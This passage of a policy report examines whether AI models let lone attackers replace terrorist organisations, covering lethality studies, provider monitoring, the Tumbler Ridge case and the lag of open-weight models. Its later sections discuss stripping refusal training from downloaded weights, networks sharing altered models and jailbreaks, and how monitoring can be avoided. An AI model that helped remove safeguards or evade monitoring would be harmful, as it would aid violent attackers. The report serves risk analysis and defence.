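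Phillips's explanation accounts for only part of the American pattern. Lone attackers in the United States also killed more people than lone attackers elsewhere, and pressure on groups would not by itself make individuals deadlier. He leaves the reason to future research, but suggests easier access to high-capacity weapons, imitation of earlier shootings, or other cultural factors as possible causes. If weapons are the main reason, the American result is weaker evidence of the drawbacks of organisation than it first appears.

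Turner and his co-authors examined the American case more closely, using 230 fatal incidents from the US Extremist Crime Database. They included only homicides because some movements try to avoid casualties, and they wanted to compare attackers who meant to kill. For every death caused by a lone actor, people acting with others outside any clear group caused about 0.4, and members of informal or formal groups just over 0.6. Most of these differences were marginal. When they counted injuries as well, the figures fell to a little over 0.2 and roughly 0.3, a much clearer difference.

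The analysis is limited to homicides, so it leaves out every attack that failed to kill. A lone actor could fail more often than a group and still do more harm when he succeeds, so these results are compatible with START's. The analysis also controlled for the number of perpetrators and the type of weapon, which removes from the comparison two of the ways a group might make an attack deadlier.

Schuurman and Carthy (2023) cite figures showing that, by 2015, lone actors made up 6% of terrorist perpetrators in the United States but carried out 25% of attacks. The difference could reflect group size rather than exceptional ability. The same percentages would arise if each lone actor carried out one attack and every other attack involved about five people. Solo plots are also common in some movements. START (2017) found that two-thirds of jihadist plots against the US homeland involved one person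 and another 16.7% involved two.

### Size, experience and frequency

Studies of whole organisations reach different results, because they can follow a group over many attacks. In *The Nature of the Beast*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) modelled the number of people that terrorist organisations killed, using negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely. An organisation's size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups were important predictors of how many people it killed, but its age, state sponsorship and host country's characteristics were not. In a companion paper, *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (2008), they found that larger organisations and those with more allies were also more likely to kill anyone at all.

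Larger organisations might kill more people because each attack is deadlier or because they attack more often. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, separated the two explanations with data on 910 groups and 10,335 events between 1968 and 2008. They put each group's attacks in order and measured the delay before the next one. The median delay was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days by its twelfth and 21 days by its twenty-fifth. The typical delay followed the rule

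delay ∝ 1 / kᵝ

where k is now the number of attacks so far. They estimated β at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1, so a group with twice as many attacks behind it waits about half as long before the next.

Deaths per attack showed no such trend. The correlation between a group's experience and the severity of its attacks was −0.024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous events killed 5.1. In a separate analysis of 80 groups whose size had been estimated, larger groups attacked more often, but their worst attacks were not significantly deadlier after controlling for frequency and experience.

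Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration mainly to added labour. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel. Each cell takes as long as before to prepare an attack, but the organisation attacks more often. They give learning a smaller role, because groups that also became more efficient with practice should have accelerated faster than the groups in the data did. On this account, the larger organisations in Asal and Rethemeyer's study killed more people mainly because they attacked more often. Clauset and Gleditsch did not test the effect of alliances, so it remains an open question.

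Only 23% of the groups had more than ten events, so the later figures describe a minority that may have been quick from the start. The analysis also compares groups with other groups, and its smallest size category covers 1 to 100 people. It shows that large organisations' attacks are no deadlier than small ones', but it doesn't show that a lone person can match either.

### Groups that merge and split

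Loose networks can also pool people for a time without becoming a permanent organisation. In 2009 Juan Camilo Bohorquez and co-authors published a model of insurgency based on this idea. An early version appears in *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*. A population of fighters consists of many attack units, each with a certain strength, which continually join with other units or break up. Eventually the distribution of unit sizes settles into a steady pattern. If a unit's strength determines how many people its attacks kill, the sizes of attacks follow the same pattern, a power law:

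frequency of attacks that kill x people ∝ x⁻ᵅ, with α = 2.5

Under this rule, an attack that kills 100 people is about 316 times rarer than one that kills 10. Very large attacks are rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve, and they don't require central command.

In *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics*, Tkacova, Idler and colleagues (2023) applied a version of the model to 3,303 deadly events in the Colombian conflict between 1989 and 2018. They estimated α at 2.54 for the whole country, very close to the prediction. Across seven regions it ranged from 2.00 to 3.18, and the power law fitted poorly in some of them. A tenfold larger event is 100 times rarer at the lower value and about 1,500 times rarer at the higher one. Tkacova and colleagues attribute the differences to the local balance of strength, because in the model large battles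 become less frequent as the two sides become more unequal.

Other processes also generate power laws, so a good fit does not show that merging and splitting produced the pattern. The early paper acknowledges that attacks might follow a power law simply because city populations do. Clauset and Gleditsch raise a more direct objection. In the model, a group's deadliest possible attack is proportional to its size, but in their data small groups were as likely as large ones to carry out very deadly attacks. The model might still hold if small groups get help from others for a single attack, but showing this would require evidence about who took part in each one.

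Clauset and Gleditsch argue that the number of people in an organisation limits how often it can attack, because people have to conceive, plan and carry out each attack. They expected the limit to be weaker for cyberterrorism, but thought that even there attackers could not escape it "without advances in general artificial intelligence".

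## Which functions of a group an AI model can replace

The claim that AI can stand in for an organisation rests on a short argument:

1. Organisations are more capable than lone attackers because they pool knowledge, labour and advice.
2. AI models supply knowledge, labour and advice.
3. Models supply them without recruitment, so the attacker does not have to let another person in on the plot.
4. Attackers who have no organisation therefore gain the most from AI.

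In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) similarly expects AI, together with advances in robotics, energy production and sensors, to let "ever-smaller groups of people" use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. The argument also assumes that attackers lack ability more than will. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. The assumption is less plausible for a stabbing, which takes little expertise.

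The premise about organisations is true, but they also provide money, hands-on training, the chance to try again after a failure, and resolve. Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger groups attacked more often but not more lethally, and attributed this mainly to extra labour. Most of that labour was physical, which a chatbot does not supply.

Organised attackers can use the same models, so the conclusion that unorganised attackers gain most holds only if organised groups have less use for them.

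### Ten functions

The table lists ten functions a group can serve for an attacker, with a judgment on whether an AI model can replace each one. The evidence is much better for some judgments than for others.

| Function | Does a model supply it? | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Yes | A reliable way to spot wrong answers |
| Planning | In part | Experience of how plans fail |
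| Fault-finding | In part | Someone to inspect the work in person |
| Mentoring | In part | An adviser who has done it before |
| Software labour | Yes, for a growing range of tasks | The skill to check the results |
| Coordination | In part, on thin evidence | Trust between members |
| Money | Only indirectly | Funds |
| Materials | No | The materials |
| Manual skill | No | Practice |
| Resolve | In part, on thin evidence | Companions who share the risk |

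Models are strongest at explanation. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models first matched the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. These scores measure knowledge, not how much a model improves an attacker's abilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that models mainly change how quickly people get information and how well it fits their needs, because a model organises existing information and adapts it to the person asking.

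Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that convenience matters in itself, since people are more likely to use information that is easy to get. Its main example is less convincing because it attributes the far higher death toll in Oklahoma City than at the Boston Marathon to better access to information. The article also lists military training among the things the Oklahoma City bombers drew on, and such training gives people practice as well as facts.

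A model can do part of a group's planning. It can turn a goal into a list of tasks, research each one and suggest alternatives when the user reports a problem. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Hudson Institute) examines online discussions among Islamic State supporters and finds few about using AI to plan operations. In those few, supporters typically used it as anyone else does, to break complicated material into manageable steps. A novice using a chatbot has not seen plans go wrong, as an experienced planner has, so he may be unable to tell a workable plan from one that merely reads well.

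*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which covers catastrophic terrorism, rates AI-assisted planning as likely to increase both the number of attempts and their success rate. It rates an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility" because AI does not remove the physical barriers to carrying out an attack. These ratings indicate how likely each increase is, not how large it would be, so the increases could be small.

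Troubleshooting takes more than explanation because the right advice depends on what has happened so far. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can ask questions and revise its advice. AISI reports that models are increasingly able to support laboratory work in real time. But a model can work only from what the user describes or photographs, and a novice may leave out an important detail. A model also can't replace an organisation's ability to try again after a failed attack.

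### Mentoring and resolve

A mentor gives instruction and encouragement. Chatbots already provide instruction, and CSIS expects them to provide more of the encouragement. People use chatbots for companionship, and an extremist group could build one that answers a recruit's questions, agrees with his grievances and keeps him talking for months. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over some of virtual planners' work.

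Both are forecasts. CSIS itself notes that people have usually entered extremist movements through friends, family, religious communities or recruiters, and that most isolated people never become terrorists. Schuurman and colleagues found that radical milieus sustain lone actors' motives, which suggests that a replacement for those ties would matter but doesn't show that a chatbot is one. A user can also close a chatbot without the embarrassment of backing out in front of human companions.

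Attackers need resolve during the attack as well as the planning. Many attacks fail because of stress and inexperience, which CSIS says AI cannot eliminate.

### Labour, coordination and money

An AI agent can do software work itself instead of telling someone how to do it. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. The most advanced systems it had tested by then could also complete, unaided, software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. Agents have improved since. Cyberattacks by single operators are therefore the natural place to look for AI replacing group members. In physical attacks, an agent that does software work replaces only the members who would have worked at a computer.

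Help with coordination matters more to cells, and to separate groups that might combine, than to a lone attacker, who has nobody to coordinate. AI could in principle translate between groups, divide up tasks and keep track of progress. Today's proxy networks, made up of armed groups that states support, were built through decades of training, supply and funding relationships. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considers whether AI could shorten that process. The paper expresses less confidence in this than in any other route from AI to terrorism that it examines, because there is no precedent for AI enabling previously infeasible cooperation between groups. Such networks depend heavily on trust, which people build by dealing with one another over time.

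AI can help people steal money, and CSIS expects it to affect terrorist finance mainly through fraud, such as fake charities, forged documents and more convincing scams. This could be significant because many groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons. However, terrorist groups are generally worse at fraud than criminals who specialise in it, and financial surveillance is improving. A lone attacker who turned to fraud would also risk being arrested for it before carrying out an attack.

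### Materials and manual skill

A model can describe a material or a technique, but the attacker still has to obtain the material and practise the technique. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs show how much an organisation can depend on skilled people. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the group made these weapons more lethal through years of trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs declined, mainly because so many skilled engineers had been killed. The group still had its cause, its leadership and years of experience with the weapon, but it could not replace the engineers quickly.

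Fighters learn such skill in war zones and can take it elsewhere. The political scientist Thomas Hegghammer found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad returned to take part in a plot at home, but that plots involving them were more likely to kill people. Training may not explain the whole difference, since people who go abroad may be more committed to begin with. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which cites this work, also reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. According to the paper, such groups have so far gained human skill from conflict zones, not AI knowledge.

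A model can supply some of what Harry Collins classed as tacit knowledge that people could have written down, but it cannot supply physical skill, which he classed separately. That would change if robots became cheap and capable enough to do skilled manual work. The breadth of Fishman's claim matters here because his prediction does not depend on language models alone.

### Better help and fewer contacts

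*AI and Bomb Plots*, a GovAI technical report on how models could help plotters without the need to recruit others, describes two ways future AI could make bomb plots more dangerous. AI could raise plotters' technical skill by giving them better help than they could otherwise get. It could also make them harder to detect, either by giving better advice on avoiding arrest or by reducing their need to contact other people.

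Evaluations of AI models concentrate on technical skill. GovAI argues that they may be neglecting the risk of detection, which is important because police foil a large fraction of bomb plots. A plotter who asks a chatbot instead of an acquaintance might learn nothing extra but still be less likely to be caught, because the acquaintance might have been an informant. A test of what a model knows about explosives would miss this effect.

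GovAI's preliminary review of historical cases found precedents for both channels. It also compares AI with the online mentoring that some plotters already receive from other terrorists. The parallels include troubleshooting, guidance tailored to the individual, and multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text. A mentor can look at a photograph, say what is wrong and suggest a correction, and a model with these abilities could do much the same.

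Nicky Reilly's case shows the limits of such help. His online contacts advised him on making his bomb, but it went off while he was stuck behind a door, and better technical advice would not have solved that problem.

The comparison with mentors shows that skill and detection have mattered in past plots, but not how many future plots would succeed because of AI. The report has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review. It deals with bomb plots, where technical help and police detection both matter a great deal. An attacker with a knife needs less technical help and already has little reason to contact anyone.

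Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorists' Dilemma* describes a similar trade-off between communication and secrecy, and adds that security takes time away from the attack. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that chatbots could ease this trade-off, but that much depends on whether supporters find chatbots that are both useful and private, which a hosted model may not be.

### The model with AI added

The illustrative model from the discussion of exposure can put a size on each of GovAI's channels, again with invented numbers. A lone actor who must complete five steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success, succeeds 7.8% of the time. Suppose an AI model raises two of the steps to 0.8 and adds no contacts. His chance becomes

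0.6³ × 0.8² = 13.8%

On these numbers, the lone attacker is almost twice as likely to succeed as the cell with two specialists, which had a 7.2% chance because any of its four contacts might expose the plot.

Suppose the cell uses a model to replace two of its four contacts, with no improvement at any step. The chance that nobody exposes the plot rises from 52% to 72%, which raises the cell's chance of success from 7.2% to 10.0%. This assumes that the two contacts gave only advice. If they also provided money or labour, the cell would lose part of this gain.

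The formula can include the provider of a hosted model as one more contact. If the provider has a chance d of noticing the lone actor's plans and alerting the police in time, his chance of success is 13.8% × (1 − d). He is better off using the model as long as d is below about 44%, which is a good deal higher than the chance that any single member of the cell would expose him.

These gains depend on no step being nearly impossible. If one of the five steps has a 0.01 chance of success and AI does not change it, the total cannot exceed 1%, however much the other steps improve. With the other four at 0.6, the lone actor succeeds 0.13% of the time. Raising two of those to 0.8 increases this to 0.23%, and raising all four to 0.95 increases it to only 0.81%. The functions that a model cannot supply, such as materials and manual skill, are therefore the first to check when someone claims that AI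 makes a difficult attack feasible.

### The sceptics' case

One sceptical argument uses the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object lets a particular user do. An adult can sit on a low wall that blocks a toddler. Similarly, what an attacker gains from a chatbot depends on his skills, money and alternatives, not only on the chatbot's abilities. For someone who can search the internet and watch instructional videos, a chatbot may save time without making anything new possible. It may also seem able to help when it cannot, for example when it gives wrong advice in a confident tone.

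CSIS argues that most terrorist groups are technically conservative. A new type of bomb that fails wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may get its members caught, while extensive testing exposes them to surveillance. Familiar methods already work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Groups do adopt new technology, but usually after businesses, states or the general public have shown that it works.

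CSIS therefore expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, rather than a large rise in sophisticated attacks. In the brief, CSIS accepts that AI may help smaller actors do things that once took a larger organisation, but denies that AI replaces an organisation's infrastructure. Advanced operations still require trust, financing and real-world experience.

Broekaert and Clarke searched the Islamic State's own material for signs that it was adopting AI. The group's Afghan and Pakistani branch published guidance on AI in its magazine in 2025 and called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted this as a mistake. The guidance showed a shallow understanding of the technology, suggesting, for example, that readers ask a chatbot for business ideas such as modest fashion. Supporters in private forums discussed more serious uses, including weapons, but the researchers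 saw more ideas than working results. They conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable scenarios more severe but has only a moderate effect on the likely ones.

Together, these points imply that AI would matter for only a narrow range of attacks. A model has little to replace in the simplest attacks, which do not need an organisation's help, and it does not supply the materials, money and people with hands-on experience that the most complex attacks need. Replacing a group's help with a model's would have the largest effect on attacks between these extremes, where someone has the means to act but lacks the advice to do it competently. The sceptics do not answer the empirical question of how many attackers fall into that range.

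### Replies to the sceptics

Small gains add up over many attempts. If 1,000 lone actors in the illustrative model each made one attempt, an increase in the success rate from 7.8% to 13.8% would mean about 60 more successful attacks, though no single attack would look unusual. Broekaert and Clarke accept that small efficiencies can compound, and CSIS agrees that they matter where lone actors are already a serious threat or where a capable group attacks often. Neither source measures the gain.

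Terrorists' conservatism about weapons is also a poor reason to expect them to ignore chatbots. Broekaert and Clarke summarise Audrey Kurth Cronin's finding that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple to use and commercially available. A chatbot fits that description far better than an autonomous weapon. A group can also keep its usual guns and bombs and use AI only to prepare the attack, which is much less risky than relying on an untested weapon.

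Clumsy early use may be a poor guide to later use. Broekaert and Clarke describe a common pattern in which groups first experiment badly, then refine their methods, then suddenly become effective, until governments and companies respond. Islamic State supporters have often tried a technology before the organisation endorsed it, so amateurish official guidance may lag behind what individuals are doing. Broekaert and Clarke also think the small number of documented plots reflects how little outsiders can see, since many foiled plots never become public.

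Later fieldwork has found wider use than the sceptics' evidence suggested. A study cited by Breaking Defense found that the Nigerian group Boko Haram used AI in planning attacks, troubleshooting weapons and designing explosive devices. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a similarly broad pattern, but also reports researchers' view that chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find. This wider use is good evidence against the claim that terrorists have shown little interest in AI, but weaker evidence against the claim that AI saves them time without giving them new abilities.

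### Whether organisations gain more

Boko Haram is an organisation, so its use of AI also raises doubts about the conclusion that the unorganised gain the most. The rival hypothesis is that organised groups gain more, because they can have several people try a model's advice and compare results, give the model to the member who knows enough to catch its errors, and train others in what works. A lone actor has to judge the advice, carry it out and notice the mistakes by himself.

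Breaking Defense describes an imagined scenario that supports this hypothesis better than it supports the outlet's own emphasis on lone attackers. In it, militants in Africa capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They use AI to translate a Russian manual and an English video, learn to use the gun, and capture more weapons with it. The translation would be useless to someone without the gun, but these militants have fighters to capture one and somewhere to practise.

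The illustrative model shows the same effect. Suppose the hard step has a 0.01 chance of success for a lone actor but a 0.5 chance for a cell whose members can train for it. The other four steps each start with a 0.6 chance for both. The cell has four contacts, each with a 0.15 chance of exposing the plot. AI then raises two of the easier steps to 0.8 for both.

| Attacker | Hard step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
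|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 0.01 | 0.13% | 0.23% | 0.10 |
| Cell | 0.5 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 2.6 |

Both attackers become about 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but the cell gains about 26 times as many percentage points as the other. AI therefore favours neither attacker when measured by the ratio, but strongly favours the cell when measured by extra successful attacks per attempt. Researchers running a statistical test of substitution therefore have to specify which comparison they are making, as well as give AI to both organised and unorganised participants.

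Which functions an AI model can replace probably depends on the kind of attack. When software can do every step, AI can substitute for much of what an organisation provides, and a lone actor may lack nothing that an organisation has. An organisation is better placed than a lone actor to use the model's advice when the attack also requires materials and hands-on skill.

Organisations also hold some attackers back. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that groups with close ties to a local population risk losing its support if they kill indiscriminately. CSIS sees a greater danger in cults and in nihilistic individuals who want mass casualties and have no supporters to lose. The same gain in skill could therefore lead to more harm from such a lone actor than from a group with reasons not to use it.

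## Hosted models and downloadable weights compared

A lone attacker who asks a chatbot for advice does not have to tell an acquaintance about his plan, but he may reveal it to a company if the model is hosted, because the provider handles every request. An open-weight model can run on his own machine, where no company sees his requests.

Some companies also run open-weight models for customers, and these hosts can see what their customers ask. Fishman considers the hosts' protections less mature than those of the leading developers and recommends that hosts set up teams to look for patterns of abuse. He expects this to slow dangerous users down, but not to stop them from running models on their own equipment.

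The table compares what a company can still do about misuse in each case.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | Yes, through training and filters | Yes, through the model's training and the host's filters | Only through training, which users can often undo |
| Monitor use | Yes | The host can, but the developer cannot | No |
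| Ban a user | Yes | The host can, but the user may find another host | No |
| Report a user to police | Yes, if staff notice him | The host can, if its staff notice him | No |
| Patch a weakness | Yes, for all users at once | The host can | Only in a new version, which users can ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | The host can stop offering it | No |

Filters, monitoring and bans do not apply to a private copy of a model, because requests to it never pass through a company's computers. Refusal training comes with the weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. A developer who discovers a weakness can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the copies they already have.

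The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to act before publishing the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It delayed the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

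Control over hosted models has gaps too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. A company can ban people only from its own service and see only what they do there.

### Monitoring and the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia who had repeatedly asked about gun violence, but did not tell the police. The user, a former student at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, later killed eight people and then herself. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* dates the attack to January 2026, but Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* puts it eight months after the suspension, which points to February.

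Brian Fishman, who had since become OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, explained the decision in November 2026 to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry that followed the murder of three girls in July 2024. He said OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning, its threshold for contacting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that chief executive Sam Altman had already apologised for not alerting them. British Columbia had sued OpenAI and Altman in September, alleging that the company chose not to warn police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

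The Tumbler Ridge case is weak evidence about uplift, because questions about gun violence do not show that the answers helped the attacker, but it is better evidence about monitoring. A provider prevents an attack only if its staff notice the attacker and refer them to the police, and the police then act in time. If staff notice 60% of attackers and refer half of those, and police stop half of the people referred, the provider prevents 15% of the attacks (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI noticed the user and suspended her account but did not refer her to the police, so the suspension alerted no one who could have intervened.

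OpenAI says it has since improved its referral process. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It published this figure on 30 October, and the inquiry also heard it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or how many users it had monitored.

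It is also unclear what kinds of threat led to the referrals. HeadTopics says they all concerned credible and imminent attack planning, but one of the two news reports that OpenAI linked in support was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him under restrictions on 13 August. If he was in custody continuously, he was arrested around 20 June, so his referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's replies.

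The number of referrals is therefore not enough to estimate how likely OpenAI is to stop an attacker. An estimate would require knowing how many attackers used ChatGPT while preparing, and how many of them the police stopped because of a referral. Some of the people referred would presumably never have attacked anyone. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing any particular statistics.

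### The provider as one more contact

In the illustrative model of help and exposure, AI improved two of the lone actor's five steps and raised his chance of success from 7.8% to 13.8%. If the provider of a hosted model has a 15% chance of exposing him in time, his chance of success falls to 11.8%, so monitoring removes about a third of his gain from AI. If he runs an equally good model privately, his chance stays at 13.8%.

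| Lone actor's access | Chance at each of the two assisted steps | Chance that a provider exposes him | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 | – | 7.8% |
| Hosted model that helps | 0.8 | 0.15 | 11.8% |
| Hosted model that refuses | 0.6 | 0.15 | 6.6% |
| Private copy, equally capable | 0.8 | 0 | 13.8% |
| Private copy, less capable | 0.7 | 0 | 10.6% |

An attacker who reveals his plan to a model that refuses to help is worse off than if he had never asked, because monitoring can expose the plan. The refusal rate alone therefore understates how much protection refusals and monitoring provide together.

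An attacker may also prefer a weaker model if it is private. A private copy that raised the two steps to about 0.74 would be as useful to him as the monitored model that raised them to 0.8. If he can get such a copy, stricter monitoring of hosted models will not reduce his chance of success any further, because he can switch to the copy. But OpenAI is still finding users to refer, so many people evidently do not switch.

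### What a private copy requires

The user has to supply what a provider otherwise would, starting with the hardware. The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory.

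Smaller models need much less hardware. An August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research institute Epoch AI, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year or less. A person with an ordinary computer may therefore have to wait first for someone to publish weights that match a hosted model, and then for a smaller model to match those.

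He could avoid the second wait by paying a hosting company, and the price is rarely an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long test, in which a model attacks a simulated network, cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with comparable hosted models from Anthropic. But the hosting company could then see his requests.

A private user also needs the skill to install a model and keep it running. Removing its safeguards takes more skill, but he does not need that skill if someone else has already removed them.

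### How a network shares the skill

One capable person can alter a model and give copies to everyone else, so the skill of a loose network's most capable member matters more than that of a typical member. If 2% of a movement's supporters could remove a model's safeguards, there is a 64% chance that at least one person in a group of 50 supporters could do it (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a 98% chance in a group of 200. These figures treat each person's skill as independent, but technically able people tend to know one another, so some networks will have several and others none.

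This kind of help suits people who have no shared leader. Someone who shares a file, unlike someone who builds a device for another attacker, does not need to know what the recipient will do with it, so sharing does not add to the number of people who know about the plot. The altered model can also remain available after the person who made it is arrested. An isolated individual gets the same benefit if a copy is on a public website.

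People can also share ways of getting past a hosted model's safeguards, but once the provider discovers a method, it can block it for everyone. An altered private copy keeps answering because the provider can't change it. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that one such model answered every request in a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism.

People who receive a shared model have to trust that the file is what the sender claims, and an altered model may perform worse than the original. Removing a model's refusals also does not give it knowledge or skill that it lacked. AISI confirms that people can redistribute copies freely, so networks can share altered models, but this does not show how often they do.

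Fishman wants the US Congress to make clear that deliberately adapting a model to facilitate violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist organisation counts as material support. Such a law might deter the few people whose altered models others depend on, but it would not remove the copies already in circulation.

### The lag behind hosted models

The most capable models have consistently been hosted ones. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

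In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It tested two open-weight models, and only on cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where an attack required 32 steps, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

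The second model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyberattacks, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests.

Other estimates vary. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. Epoch AI has published later figures for particular skills.

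| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | Tested April 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
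| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a trend, because they come from different tests and models. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap if outside companies run the open-weight models badly.

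Downloadable models can fall further behind when hosted models improve suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI has recorded. That July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could attack a well-protected company.

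The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The two kinds of model may therefore differ much less in what an attacker can get from them than in ability.

A lag delays access but does not prevent it. If a hosted model acquires a dangerous ability in January and the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will have it between May and August. From then on, people can use it without monitoring for as long as copies exist. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models improve as quickly as hosted ones, only later. The ability would stay limited to hosted models only if every developer able to match it withheld the weights.

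AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. How much this helps depends on the defence. A software company with early access to the best hosted model may be able to fix many flaws in a few months, but the owners of stations, schools and public squares usually need much longer to change how they protect people.

### Testing before an irreversible release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot undo the decision later, so its tests have to account for how users may modify the model. In 2025, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace and co-authors at the company ran a worst-case test in which they altered a model to see how dangerous someone else could make it.

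In a study summarised by Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A high score on such a test does not amount to laboratory skill. According to Zhang, the study concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI released the models in August 2025.

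The comparison with other open-weight models applies the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. The similar scores matter a great deal by this standard, because an attacker without gpt-oss could have downloaded one of the others. Kapoor and co-authors developed the idea into a framework for open models in 2024. Their framework also covers how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.

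How much gpt-oss added depends on the baseline, which Zhang notes is often difficult to establish. It added little on the biology test compared with existing open-weight models, but it gave users access without the monitoring or bans that come with hosted models of similar ability.

Even a careful worst-case test measures only what the testers can achieve at the time. People may later find better ways to use the same weights, and the developer can no longer withdraw them. Zhang reports that British and American government bodies recognise restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

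### The case for open release

Restricting publication would also sacrifice benefits that AISI attributes to open-weight models. Organisations can run these models without sending their data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change without warning. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's staff do in some of their safety work.

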